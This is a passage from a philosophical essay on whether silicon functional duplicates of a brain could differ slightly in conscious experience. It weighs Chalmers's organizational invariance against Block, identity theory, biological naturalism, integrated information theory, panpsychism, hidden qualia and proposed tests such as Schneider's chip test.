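No such evidence is available when a switch exchanges neurons for silicon, because the subject never reports a change. In 1975, Shoemaker called it incoherent to suppose that a person's colour experiences could be inverted undetectably. According to Chalmers, Shoemaker later thought that an unnoticed change would not be so surprising in the case of the switch, because flipping it interferes unnaturally with how the subject's mind works. Chalmers doubts that the interference is unnatural, since surgeons might one day replace brain tissue routinely.

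Shoemaker's argument doesn't transfer well to small differences. It would be absurd if nobody could know whether her own pains felt like anything. But ordinary talk about how things look and feel never required people to know the exact shade of their red, so it isn't absurd if they can't. Someone can therefore accept that absent qualia are impossible and still believe that the copy's red is slightly darker.

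### Block's hydraulic computer

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, accepts that people know how their pains feel and that this knowledge may require a causal connection, but he denies the third step of Shoemaker's argument. A hydraulic computer works by pumping fluid through pipes, and it would stop if the fluid drained away. This is true even though an electrical computer could have the same functional organization and contain no fluid. In the same way, the feeling of a human pain may be essential to the pain's effects, even if some other system could produce the same effects with "ersatz pain" that feels like nothing.

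Block's own candidate for such a system is an artificial body with a hollow head. A small man inside it looks up each incoming signal in an enormous table and presses the buttons listed there. The body behaves just as a particular human being would. Block argues that even if it feels nothing, which he doesn't insist on, this would be no reason to think that human feelings have no effects.

He puts the mistake down to an ambiguity. The claim that the feeling makes no difference to what pain causes could mean either of two things:

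- *Strong reading:* pain could lack its feeling and still have all the same effects.
- *Weak reading:* some state without that feeling could have all the same effects as pain.

The possibility of absent qualia trivially implies the weak reading but not the strong one. Shoemaker needs the strong reading to make it plausible that the feeling is unknowable. On the weak reading, he would have to assume that nobody can know about a feature if something else could have done its job, which Block thinks begs the question. Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, but the comparison with the hydraulic computer seems to show that a feature can be replaceable and still have effects.

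Block contrasts the fluid with the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, which could have been green instead of red without affecting how the computer works. The copy's darker red could be more like the fluid, though people who hear about an unnoticeable difference in experience probably imagine something like the colour of the wires. The darker red could cause the copy to say "red" and reach for the apple, just as the lighter red causes the person to. Both experiences would then have effects, and only the *difference* between them would be functionally idle.

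Shoemaker might object that if either shade would have caused the same belief, the belief isn't knowledge of which shade it is. This seems right, but it is only a minor problem. Someone who sees a white wall still knows that it is white, even though a very slightly different white would have led her to the same belief.

### Lost causation and lost correlation

If no experience has physical effects, then the difference between two shades of red is no more idle than the difference between agony and feeling nothing. So an epiphenomenalist who rejects small differences because they do nothing must reject all qualia for the same reason. Many philosophers would welcome that conclusion. Baysan notes in *Rejecting Epiphobia* that many regard a theory as refuted if it leads to epiphenomenalism. But Chalmers can't reason like this while treating epiphenomenalism as a serious option.

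Chalmers isn't strictly an epiphenomenalist, however. In his reply to Shoemaker and other critics, he favours the view that basic physical dispositions rest on properties that are themselves experiential, or that are the raw material of experience, so that experience helps cause things. He ranks epiphenomenalism second, and third the view that consciousness acts on the physical world, perhaps through quantum mechanics. But he thinks that on all three views one can explain behaviour without any deep appeal to experience. So even if he adopts a view on which qualia have effects, he can't complain that a small difference in experience adds nothing to the explanation of what people do, because large differences, and experience as a whole, add nothing either.

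He can still complain that small differences would spoil the *correlation* between experience and cognition, as he does about large ones. In the same reply, he grants that if inverted qualia are possible, the subject of the switching experiment will have false beliefs about her past qualia, and even that she won't realize by introspection that her qualia are different. But he is surprised that she doesn't notice the flip itself, since a massive change in her experience would be "a major phenomenal event" to which she has no access. He also says there, more than ten years before the book in which Mogensen found the same reversal, that the Fading Qualia argument is in some ways the stronger of the two. He finds it even stranger for someone to be continually and completely out of touch with faded experiences than to be briefly out of touch with changing ones.

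Nearly all of this depends on how large the mismatch is and how long it lasts. A flip that darkens red by one shade is not a major event, and someone who misses it isn't out of touch with her experience in any ordinary sense. We can illustrate this with some made-up numbers. Suppose that the woman with the switch rates how dark a red looks to her on a scale from 0 to 100. With the neural circuit in control, her ratings are right on average but vary at random, with a typical error of 4 points. If the silicon circuit darkens her experience by *d* points without affecting her ratings, then

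typical error = √(4² + *d*²).

Her typical error rises from 4 points to about 4.1 when *d* is 1, and to about 40.2 when *d* is 40. A slight mismatch therefore leaves her judgements almost as trustworthy as before, while a gross one makes them nearly worthless. If the correlation matters because it lets people know their own minds, breaking it slightly does little harm.

Chalmers could reply that the correlation between experience and cognition matters because it is a law of nature, and even a slight mismatch would make that law false. A tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's theory of gravitation. But astronomers had measured that discrepancy. The evidence that experience matches cognition comes from people's judgements about their own experiences, which are precise enough to support a match only to within roughly the threshold of noticing. An exact match may well be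 the simpler hypothesis, but then the reason to believe it is its simplicity rather than the oddity of an unnoticed change.

A better objection concerns what keeps slight mismatches slight. In 1879, William James argued that if pleasure and displeasure had no effects, it would be a mere coincidence that people generally enjoy what is good for them and dislike what harms them. Robinson answers in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that natural selection shapes the brain's reward system, and that pleasure is whatever feeling this system produces. A slight mismatch is compatible with this answer, because a slightly duller headache is still unpleasant. But natural selection can't limit a mismatch that is functionally idle. If the material of a brain can darken the experience of red by one shade with no effect on function, nothing in the brain's functioning prevents a different material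 from turning it into an experience of blue.

Chalmers's simple explanation is that such a change never happens because experience depends on organization alone. Someone who believes in small differences needs a law under which organization fixes nearly everything about an experience and the material adjusts it only slightly. Without such a law, she has no reason to expect the differences to be small, and if they might be large, Chalmers's original complaint applies fully to her view.

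## Theories on which the substrate would affect experience

A law under which organization fixes most of an experience and the material adjusts it slightly would look less contrived if it followed from a theory we had other reasons to believe. Several theories of consciousness give the material some role, but their defenders mostly ask whether a machine could be conscious at all, and seldom whether it might experience red as slightly darker than we do. We therefore have to work out whether each theory implies that functional isomorphs can differ in experience, and if so by how much.

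### Experiences as brain processes

The *mind-brain identity theory*, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, holds that an experience is a process in the brain, much as water is H₂O. An experience of red, for example, might be a certain pattern of neural activity. A silicon isomorph has no neurons, so it would lack that pattern and therefore the experience. The theory thus directly contradicts organizational invariance.

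But the theory doesn't imply which experience, if any, the isomorph has instead. A process that isn't N may still be an experience, just as something that isn't H₂O may still be a liquid. To say which experience it is, an identity theorist needs a further claim, most obviously that physically similar processes are similar experiences.

With that addition the theory does predict slight differences, but mainly in cases that Chalmers doesn't discuss. Suppose two brains are both made of neurons, but one contains a slightly different version of some protein, which does exactly the same job. The brains are isomorphs and physically almost alike, so their experiences should be almost alike too. But silicon chips and neurons are physically very different. If experiences are only as similar as their physical bases, there is no reason to expect that replacing neurons with silicon would darken red by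 one shade rather than change it beyond recognition. An identity theorist could reply that the relevant similarity is mostly organizational, but this assumes what the theory was supposed to establish.

Even the prediction about proteins depends on how much physical detail N includes. If N includes every molecule, hardly any two people have ever had exactly the same experience. If it includes only the features that all healthy neurons share, the slight difference disappears.

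### Biological views

Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* formulates a "biological requirement" that having experiences requires having biological states. If this is true and silicon chips have no biological states, the silicon copy experiences nothing. The requirement doesn't make experiences vary with the amount or kind of biology in a system, so it doesn't support the claim that the copy would experience a slightly darker red.

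Schwitzgebel sorts biological views into two kinds in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* On some, computers of familiar designs can't do everything that conscious animals do. Others, such as John Searle's, allow that a computer could do everything a conscious animal does and still lack consciousness. Searle held that brains produce consciousness through specific causal powers, which a machine doesn't acquire just by running the right program. His view therefore applies directly to isomorphs, and the difference it allows is between having experience and having none.

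Godfrey-Smith (2023) is among those who doubt that the computer could do the same things. He thinks that nervous systems are special and that an artificial system would need different hardware to be even as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. Seth makes a similar argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and doubts that anyone could replace neurons with silicon without changing how the brain works. One of his examples, from Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Another example is that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so their signalling depends partly on their metabolism.

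These examples make it less likely that silicon isomorphs could exist, but if anything they also make it less likely that such isomorphs would differ in experience. If nitric oxide affects how neurons respond, it is part of the brain's functional organization, and an isomorph must contain something that does its job. The more a brain's biology contributes to its functioning, the less biology is left that could alter experience without affecting function. A keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, goes furthest, arguing that roles and what fills them are "inextricably related" in living conscious beings. If so, there would be no isomorph to experience the darker red.

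Following an argument of Ned Block's, Seth says that even if the replacement were possible, the thought experiment would beg the question against anyone who thinks the substrate matters, and that a person's experience could change without her noticing. His view allows differences of any size and doesn't favour small ones.

Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) is about systems that carry out the same computations in different ways. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block explains the paper's main distinction. A *role* is an abstract pattern of what causes what, and a *realizer* is whatever carries the pattern out. For example, gears and electrical relays can both realize addition. Block asks whether consciousness also requires a particular kind of realizer, and he gives each answer a probability of 50 percent.

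Block thinks that if realizers matter at all, their mechanism matters rather than their material. Neurons that used different ions might do just as well as ours, he thinks, if they worked in a similar way. Carroll suggests that the difference between an abacus and an electronic calculator might therefore matter, while the difference between a wooden abacus and an iron one would not, and Block agrees. On this view, some changes of substrate would not change experience at all.

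Block's main candidate for a mechanism that matters is electrochemical signalling. Brains turn electrical signals inside cells into chemical signals between them, and back again. He notes that comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have a purely electrical nervous system at one stage and did not give rise to more complex animals, though he admits that the evidence about their place in evolution is unsettled. But even if chemical signalling did help complex brains to evolve, this would show that it is useful, and an isomorph without any chemistry would by stipulation have the same advantage.

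SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, endorses a complaint it attributes to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, that Block's view doesn't specify a mechanism. If a chemical signal matters because of how it affects other neurons, another device with the same effects should work equally well. If it matters in some other way, Block needs to explain how. This is a reasonable demand, although Chalmers can't explain how organization produces experience either. Until someone describes how the chemistry contributes, we also can't work out whether replacing chemical signals would end experience, change it greatly or change it slightly.

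### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory defines consciousness in terms of causal structure and doesn't mention any material, though it is often grouped with views on which function isn't enough for consciousness. It identifies experience with integrated information, and Moon and Pae (2018) explain how to calculate this in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. A system's present state and the causal connections among its elements determine how probable each possible past and future state is. The system generates *information* to the extent that these probabilities differ from the ones that would apply if its present state were unknown. The information is *integrated* to the extent that cutting the system into parts would destroy it, measured at the cut that destroys the least.

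Suppose, for example, that a system has two components, A and B, and that each always takes on the state the other had a moment ago. If A is now on and B is off, only one of the four conceivable previous states is possible, with A off and B on. If someone cuts the connections and feeds each component random signals instead, one can infer nothing from A's present state about the past of either. The information therefore belongs to the pair, and the calculation gives the same result whether A and B are neurons or relays.

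Chalmers's isomorphs have matching components with matching dependencies, so they should have the same integrated information at the level of those components. If experience depends on that level, integrated information theory predicts no difference in experience between the person and the silicon copy.

This level might not be the one that counts, however. A chip's internal parts are nothing like a neuron's. In the version of the theory that Moon and Pae review, experience arises at whichever scale of space and time has the most integrated information. In the person, this might be the scale of whole neurons, and in the copy, the scale of the circuits inside each chip. The copy might then contain many tiny experiences and no experience of an apple. So depending on how engineers build the chips, the theory predicts either the same experience or a radically different one, and it is hard to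 see how it would predict a slight difference, such as a slightly darker red.

The theory does allow systems with the same inputs and outputs to differ completely in consciousness. Moon and Pae call the unconscious ones "functional zombies". Their internal connections differ from those of their conscious counterparts, so the two aren't isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, but such systems are central to the "unfolding argument" about whether anyone could test the theory.

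### Panpsychism and organizational invariance

*Panpsychism* is the view that mind is fundamental and exists throughout the world. One argument for it starts from the idea that physics describes how particles behave but not what they are like in themselves. Their intrinsic nature may be experiential, or it may be something that yields experience when particles combine in the right way, a view called *panprotopsychism*. Chalmers ranks a view of this kind above epiphenomenalism, so any conflict between such views and organizational invariance would be a problem for his own position.

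In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that panpsychism is incompatible with organizational invariance, the view that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple with transistors or vacuum tubes that do the same job. If she then has a different experience or none, organizational invariance is false. If her experience is the same, Sebastián argues, panpsychism faces a problem, because the replacements can differ from neurons as much as one likes in the number and arrangement of their particles. The intrinsic nature of the particles then seems to have no influence on which experience she has.

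A panpsychist could say that the intrinsic nature of particles explains only why there is experience at all, and that something else determines what it is like. Sebastián answers that this gives up panpsychism's main attraction. Panpsychists explain why physical facts seem compatible with a complete absence of experience by saying that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of particles. But one can also conceive of the same physical facts accompanied by different experiences, and panpsychists can't explain this in the same way if that nature doesn't settle which experiences people have.

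The argument seems to omit a middle position. Neurons and chips consist of the same basic particles, so the nature of those particles could contribute to every experience while all the differences between experiences came from organization. Panpsychists who say this still need to explain why organization at the level of neurons matters but the finer arrangement of particles doesn't, and it isn't obvious how they could.

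Sebastián also considers a compromise, very close to the apple case, in which isomorphs share only the *structure* of their experience. The copy's red would be related to its other colours just as the person's red is to hers. The two reds would be different but "supersimilar", meaning there is no experiential way to tell them apart. He finds it unclear in what sense they would then be different experiences. He doesn't accept change blindness as a precedent, since people can notice the changes involved. However, research on change blindness led Chalmers to concede in 2010 that the circuit-switching argument is "something less than a reductio".

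Sebastián's objection is less decisive than it seems, because two experiences can differ even though a subject can't tell them apart, as the argument about matching paint chips suggests. But although the compromise makes differences undetectable, it doesn't make them small, since supersimilar experiences needn't be similar in the ordinary sense. If a creature's colour experience were symmetrical, swapping every shade for its opposite could preserve the structure of that experience, and the difference would be enormous.

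In a second argument, Sebastián imagines a world that is physically just like ours but has two kinds of basic particle, which behave identically. Only one kind has the intrinsic nature that experience requires. Marta, who lives there, has a terrible headache, and surgeons fit her with a switch that replaces the circuit responsible for it with a duplicate made of the other kind of particle. Flipping the switch removes her pain, but she doesn't notice. Sebastián argues that if panpsychism is true, we can't tell whether our own world is like Marta's, so panpsychists have no reason to believe in organizational invariance.

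This relies on the demanding principle that a fact doesn't support a hypothesis if, in some relevant possible world, the fact holds and the hypothesis is false. By that standard, a panpsychist would also have no evidence that her neighbours are conscious, since they might be made of the wrong particles. She can reply that a world with one kind of intrinsic nature is simpler than a world with two kinds that behave identically. Marta's case shows that panpsychism allows a hidden difference between feeling agony and feeling nothing, but it doesn't make such a difference likely.

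Panpsychists cannot predict how much isomorphs' experiences would differ. Block complains in the interview with Carroll that panpsychism replaces the problem of explaining consciousness with that of explaining how small bits of it combine into a conscious human. Without rules for combining them, nobody can calculate what happens to an experience of red when a chip contains more electrons than a neuron, or has them arranged differently.

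### Indeterminate experience

In his reply to the Fading Qualia argument, Mogensen treats a vivid experience as a pattern of activity across a whole brain. On this view, the systems in the middle of the series are borderline cases of that vivid experience, not cases of a dimmer one. He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose metal admirers gradually replace with gold, keeping its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

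Mogensen makes this more precise with a theory on which a statement can be true to a degree, depending on how many acceptable ways of sharpening a vague word make it true. Suppose the acceptable standards for a brain range from at least 30 percent neurons to at least 70 percent, and all count equally. A system that is 60 percent neurons then meets three-quarters of the standards, so the statement that it has the original experience is true to degree 0.75. When no neurons remain, the statement is simply false. The degree of truth of a statement about a vivid experience declines along the series, while the vividness stays the same.

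This works only if no part of the pattern is conscious by itself. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and produce someone who hears the crowd normally, sees nothing and insists that he can see. Mogensen rules this out by assuming that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Chalmers has accepted a view of this kind, so it would be awkward for him to object. The assumption also rules out a silicon copy that sees a slightly darker red, because the copy either has the original experience or has none.

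Mogensen considers another version for people who think that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries. In this analogy, someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. An experience might likewise represent the same bright uniforms while the process that carries it degrades. Mogensen adds that people find out what their experience is like mainly by attending to what it represents, so if Joe's experience differed from the original in some other respect, his failure to notice would hardly be baffling.

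This last remark helps someone who believes in small differences, since it explains why a subject might miss a difference without being at fault. But it doesn't require the difference to be small. It also fits the apple case badly, because an experience of a darker red would ordinarily represent the apple as darker. The believer would have to say that the person and the copy represent exactly the same shade, but that representing it feels slightly different in silicon.

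In *Thinking About Consciousness* (2002), David Papineau finds indeterminacy elsewhere, arguing that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a complete silicon copy of a person has experiences like ours. In humans, an experience of red always involves both a certain role and certain neural material. People form their concept of the experience by having it, and nothing about how they use the concept determines whether it refers to the role or to the material. Studying more humans won't settle the question, because they all have both, and the copy's reports won't settle it either, because they would be the same in both cases. On this view, one way of making the concept precise implies that the copy has exactly the person's experience and another implies that it lacks that experience, but neither implies that the copy's red is determinately one shade darker.

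### Shiller's hidden qualia

Shiller's argument for hidden qualia starts from introspection rather than from the material of the brain. It assumes that conscious states really do have qualia, and that qualia don't consist, even partly, in people's beliefs about their experiences. He admits that both assumptions are controversial. The second rules out theories on which a state is conscious only if its owner has a suitable thought about it.

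Given the assumptions, Shiller argues that hidden qualia are possible because hiddenness comes in degrees. The hum of an air conditioner is partly hidden from someone absorbed in a lecture, because she would have to turn her attention to it to notice it. Other qualia might take more effort to notice. He thinks it would be arbitrary to allow qualia that are hidden up to some point and none beyond it, so completely hidden qualia should be possible too. He argues similarly about beliefs. Through introspection, someone may believe that she is experiencing rose-red, or only that she is experiencing some colour or other, and she may be certain or have just an inkling. He concludes that no such belief is required, since any minimum of detail or confidence would be arbitrary.

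This conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who thinks that every quale must have some possible influence on belief can accept arbitrarily small influences and still reject the case of no influence at all. Similarly, a difference that takes two million trials to detect is still detectable, unlike one that no number of trials could reveal. Shiller's other arguments for possibility avoid this problem. One is that many animals seem to have experiences but lack the sophistication to form beliefs about them. Another is that if qualia and beliefs are distinct things, a principle that goes back to David Hume implies that either could exist without the other.

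Shiller's exceptionality argument is meant to show that people *actually* have hidden qualia. Human vision misses ultraviolet light and tiny objects because seeing them wouldn't have helped our ancestors enough to justify the resources it would have required. Introspection presumably evolved under similar limits, so it would be exceptional if it detected every quale. This is plausible, but limited introspection might miss details of the qualia it detects without missing any quale completely.

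He also describes five kinds of qualia that people might have without being able to tell:

- *Remote qualia* would arise in regions with few connections to the cortex, such as the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.
- *Duplicate qualia* would arise because both hemispheres process much of the same sensory information, so that some experiences come in nearly identical pairs.
- *Qualia static* would come from the random firing of neurons, like the crackle of a radio.
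- *Sleep qualia* would occur in deep sleep, when neurons remain active but memory and perhaps introspection do not work normally.
- *Constant qualia* would always be present and would never change, so there would be little use in noticing them.

None of the five has to be likely for the argument to work. If each has a 10 percent chance of existing and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But they aren't fully independent, because all five require that a quale can be hidden. If there is a 50 percent chance that it can, and each kind then has a 20 percent chance of existing, each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one exists falls to about 34 percent. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller* (2017) raises the possibility that a process becomes conscious only when introspection connects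 it to the brain's model of itself. Hidden qualia would then be impossible, which would rule out all five.

Hidden qualia in Shiller's sense need not depend on the substrate, and he says they can be as vivid as any others. If organizational invariance is true and a person has vivid hidden qualia in her cerebellum, her silicon isomorph has the same ones. The same would hold for qualia static, since an isomorph has to reproduce the random firing with the same probabilities. Shiller's arguments support part of what a believer in the darker red needs, that experience can include more than introspection reveals, but they give no reason to think that silicon would make a difference to experience.

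### How large the differences would be

| View | Could isomorphs differ in experience? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes | Unspecified for silicon; perhaps slight between nearly identical brains |
| Biological requirement, Searle | Yes | Total |
| Seth, Godfrey-Smith | Silicon isomorphs probably can't exist | Unspecified |
| Block's mechanisms | Yes, if the mechanisms differ | Unspecified |
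| Integrated information theory | Only if the scale that counts differs | None or radical |
| Panpsychism | Perhaps | Unspecified |
| Mogensen's holism | Yes | Total, with indeterminate cases along the way |
| Papineau's indeterminacy | No fact of the matter | None that is determinate |
| Shiller's hidden qualia | Not because of anything Shiller argues | Not applicable |

None of these theories predicts that a silicon copy's red would be slightly darker. Those that make definite predictions about silicon mostly predict a complete loss of experience or no change. The others don't specify how large a difference would be, so a slight one is possible, but they give no more reason to expect a slight difference than a large one.

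Someone could still conclude that the differences are small by combining one of the open-ended theories with Chalmers's own argument. Suppose she accepts the identity theory because of the evidence that ties experience to the brain, and concludes that silicon would make some difference to how red looks. Suppose she also agrees with Chalmers that an attentive person couldn't miss a large change when the switch flips. She should then expect the difference to be small, for reasons that have nothing to do with protecting a theory about small differences. But she would still need to explain why replacing every neuron in the visual cortex with something physically so different changes her experience by less than she can notice, and the identity theory doesn't explain this.

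## Whether any experiment could bear on the question

If theory doesn't settle whether silicon would darken red, an experiment might. Chalmers considers having the switch installed in his own head and reporting what happens, but thinks there would be no point, because "we know what the result will be". He says he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that organization fixes qualia, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute.

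These remarks fit together badly. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely on the first. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if experience stays the same) / P(result if experience changes).

Functional isomorphs give the same reports with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a report doesn't change the odds that experience has changed. This is true whether the change would be from red to blue or by a single shade. Chalmers's stronger conviction wouldn't be further evidence, since he would acquire it whether or not his experience had changed. His case against a large change is that it would be strange not to notice one, and we can see that without surgery.

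The operation could still show that silicon can take over from neurons without disturbing anything, which Cao and Seth doubt. But if the subject said that the apple had turned blue, the obvious conclusion would be that the two circuits weren't isomorphs.

A difference between isomorphs is therefore untestable, at least directly. Being untestable is a different fault from being ad hoc, which depends on why someone introduces a hypothesis. A suspect who mentions a twin brother only after learning that a camera filmed him is being ad hoc, but the police can test his claim by looking for the twin. Conversely, nobody can test whether an even number of raindrops fell on Rome on the day Augustus died, but the hypothesis that it was even isn't ad hoc, because nobody needs it to save another claim. It would be silly to believe that the number was even, or to conclude from the lack of a test that there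 was no number.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an experiment with a less predictable result. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors temporarily suppress one region of a person's brain and have a chip take over its function while the person introspects. If the person reports that part of their experience is missing, the procedure stops. Otherwise the doctors go on to the next region, perhaps until no neurons remain. Schneider would take a complete replacement with no reported loss as good evidence that the chips support consciousness. One failure wouldn't show that they can't, because the engineers might have made a mistake. Schneider (2016) mentions carbon nanotubes and graphene as alternatives to silicon for the chips.

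Either result is possible because these chips are not exact functional copies. Schneider thinks chips and brains will always differ at a microscopic scale, and the question is whether they can match at a coarser one. A chip might do a region's work well enough for the person to keep talking and driving, but she might still notice a loss. The test is therefore more informative than Chalmers's switch, but it addresses a different question. If she reports a loss, something in her brain has registered it, so the chip and the region differ in function.

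Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem", because anyone who distrusts a fully silicon person's reports has little reason to trust those of someone who is half silicon. Schwitzgebel later found the same problem in the Fading Qualia argument. He and Udell add that the problem arises whether or not introspection is fallible. If genuine introspection can't go wrong, a doubter will say that the fully silicon person only seems to introspect, and should suspect the same of someone who is almost fully silicon. If introspection can go wrong, a chip that sends out the right signals for thirst will lead a person to conclude that she is thirsty whether or not she feels it.

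People who already trust the silicon person's reports don't need the test. Schneider could reply that in the early stages the person is still a nearly normal human being, so we should believe them. But Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume that the loss of experience would come early, or that the person could detect it by introspection.

Even if everybody trusted the subject, the test could not rule out slight differences, because she could honestly report "no change" when a change was too small for her to notice. Schneider's gradual procedure makes this problem worse, because unnoticeable steps can add up, as they can in Chalmers's series. The test would be better if the doctors occasionally switched back to the original tissue, so that she could compare the latest stage with the first.

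### Experience that nobody can report

Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), argue that it is impossible to test theories on which activity in the brain's sensory areas can be enough for an experience, without the attention, memory and decision-making that people need to report it. They imagine a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons isolate a patient's colour areas. The areas stay exactly as active as before, but can no longer send signals to the parts of the brain responsible for thought and speech.

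When the doctors show this patient a red apple, she recognizes an apple but says that she sees no colour. If they tell her that her colour areas are active, she looks again and says she still sees none. Red no longer excites or calms her as it used to, since that would also require a connection. Yet the theories imply that she is experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett argue that if her sincere denial doesn't count against this, nothing could, and they conclude that such theories are not scientific.

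A real patient comes fairly close to this case. Block's *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity* describes GK, a man with a brain injury who could identify a single object on either side but, when there was one on each side, denied seeing the one on the left. Geraint Rees found that when the object he denied seeing was a face, GK's face area responded almost as strongly as when he reported seeing a face. Whether he experienced the face without knowing it depends on whether the brain mechanisms that produce reports also help produce experience, which is what the researchers wanted to find out.

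Block replies to the charge of untestability that his view requires only that people sometimes have experiences they don't *actually* access, not experiences that nobody could access. He cites an experiment from Victor Lamme's laboratory in which subjects see a circle of eight rectangles for half a second, then a grey screen, then another circle. A line marks one position, and they say whether the rectangle there has turned. If the line appears with the second circle, they do only as well as if they had retained four of the eight rectangles. If it appears during the grey interval, even 1.5 seconds after the first circle has gone, they do as well as if they had retained almost seven. Block infers that they experienced nearly all the rectangles, though they could access only about half at once.

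Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, doubts that such results can settle the matter. The subjects' brains evidently hold information about nearly seven rectangles, but the information might be unconscious until the line singles some of it out. Phillips shows that the same kind of reply works against experiments that seem to favour Block's opponents. He also thinks Cohen and Dennett's argument counts at most against experience without any function. An experience that affected only someone's mood, or that she could access only indirectly, would still have a function.

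Block can answer Cohen and Dennett because a line could have pointed to any of the rectangles. But nothing could point to the difference between the person's red and the silicon copy's, because that difference has no functional effect. This case provides even less evidence than the perfect experiment, where the patient at least stops reporting colour. By Cohen and Dennett's standard, then, the claim that the two reds differ falls outside science. The argument doesn't count against either experience taken separately, since both the person and the copy attend to the apple, remember it and call it red, and so meet Cohen and Dennett's conditions for seeing red.

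### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a related problem for integrated information theory and other theories that tie consciousness to a system's internal causal structure. Integrated information theory implies that a network is unconscious if signals only ever move forward through it and never loop back. The *unfolding argument* runs as follows:

1. Researchers find out what people experience from what they say and do.
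2. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a given period. To build it, one gives each moment its own layer of components, so that a signal that would have gone back to component B goes forward to a copy of B in the next layer.
3. The two networks therefore pass and fail the same behavioural tests.
4. A theory that requires loops implies that the first network may be conscious and that the second is not.
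5. If the tests are good evidence of consciousness, they count equally for the second network, and the theory is false. If they aren't, they can't support the theory in the first place.

Unfolding a network can take an enormous number of components. If the network updates every millisecond, unfolding one second of its activity takes a thousand layers. So the original and the unfolded network are not functional isomorphs, and Chalmers's principle leaves open whether their experiences match.

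Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized the argument in *Falsification and Consciousness*. Ganesh (2021) restates their reasoning in *No Substitute for Functionalism* before criticizing it. An experiment on consciousness yields two kinds of data. One is data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan, from which a theory predicts what the subject experiences. The other is the subject's reports, from which the researchers infer what she experiences. The theory fails if the inferred experience isn't among those it predicts.

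Suppose someone could alter a system's internal workings, without changing any of its reports, so that the theory predicted an experience incompatible with the one it predicted before. The experience inferred from the reports would stay the same, so it couldn't match both predictions. Either the theory is already false, or inferences from reports are unreliable. Kleiner and Hoel add that making a theory's predictions depend strictly on reports doesn't solve the problem, because prediction and inference could then never conflict and the theory would be unfalsifiable.

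Ganesh answers that some alterations don't change a theory's prediction. Two artificial neural networks can have different numbers of hidden units, the components between input and output, and still produce the same outputs. A theory on which experience depends on the number of hidden units would be vulnerable to the argument, because it would predict different experiences for the two networks. But a theory on which experience depends only on abstract states, however the components encode them, would predict the same experience for both. The argument therefore applies only to theories on which experience varies with something that reports don't reveal.

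This protects a very coarse form of functionalism. It doesn't protect theories on which the arrangement of components matters, and Chalmers describes functional organization at that level. The theories that survive also come close to the other half of Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma, because the less their predictions can vary while reports stay the same, the less any report could contradict them.

Defenders of integrated information theory, including Naotsugu Tsuchiya, have answered that researchers should test a theory on human beings, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then use it to judge stranger systems. An unfolded network's report that it is conscious would not be evidence by itself. This approach seems reasonable, though it requires extrapolating a long way from people to everything else. The dispute continued in 2025, when a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience*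 that the theory's core claims are untestable, and Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal. Schwitzgebel lists many difficulties for the theory in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) but judges that nobody has decisively refuted it.

The half of the argument that concerns refutation doesn't apply to slight differences, for a reason Ganesh mentions only as a minor point. Kleiner and Hoel assume that a report lets us infer one definite experience. If it lets us infer only a range, two incompatible predictions can both fall within it. Suppose a theory predicts shade 3 for a person and shade 4 for her silicon copy, and their identical reports are consistent with any shade from 2 to 5. The reports contradict neither prediction. If the theory had predicted red for one and blue for the other, trustworthy reports would have refuted it. This imprecision protects the hypothesis of slight differences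 from refutation, but it also prevents the reports from supporting it.

### Whether there would be anything to explain

Beaton (2009), in *Qualia and Introspection*, argues that undetectable differences in experience would rule out ordinary scientific explanation of qualia. In his view, a good explanation connects facts at two levels, as when facts about how H₂O molecules move and bond explain why water freezes, boils and flows. Someone who understood both sets of facts could not rationally accept the molecular facts and deny that H₂O behaves like water.

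Two people with undetectably inverted colours may differ at the lower level, perhaps in their neurons. But they don't differ at the higher level, where people talk, choose and describe their feelings. Each says "it feels like this" and goes on to say the same things about it. The physical difference could explain a higher-level difference, but an observer could find no such difference to explain. Beaton concludes that any reason to believe in a mental difference would have to come from introspection, and he doubts that introspection provides one.

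He allows one exception. In 1982, Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that the searing quality of a pain might *be* a firing rate of 60 hertz in a certain pathway. If a complete analysis of the mental could show that a physical difference of the right kind is a difference in feeling, we would have a reason to believe in such differences in feeling that didn't depend on introspection. Beaton rejects this strategy because he thinks it comes close to denying that the mental level is real.

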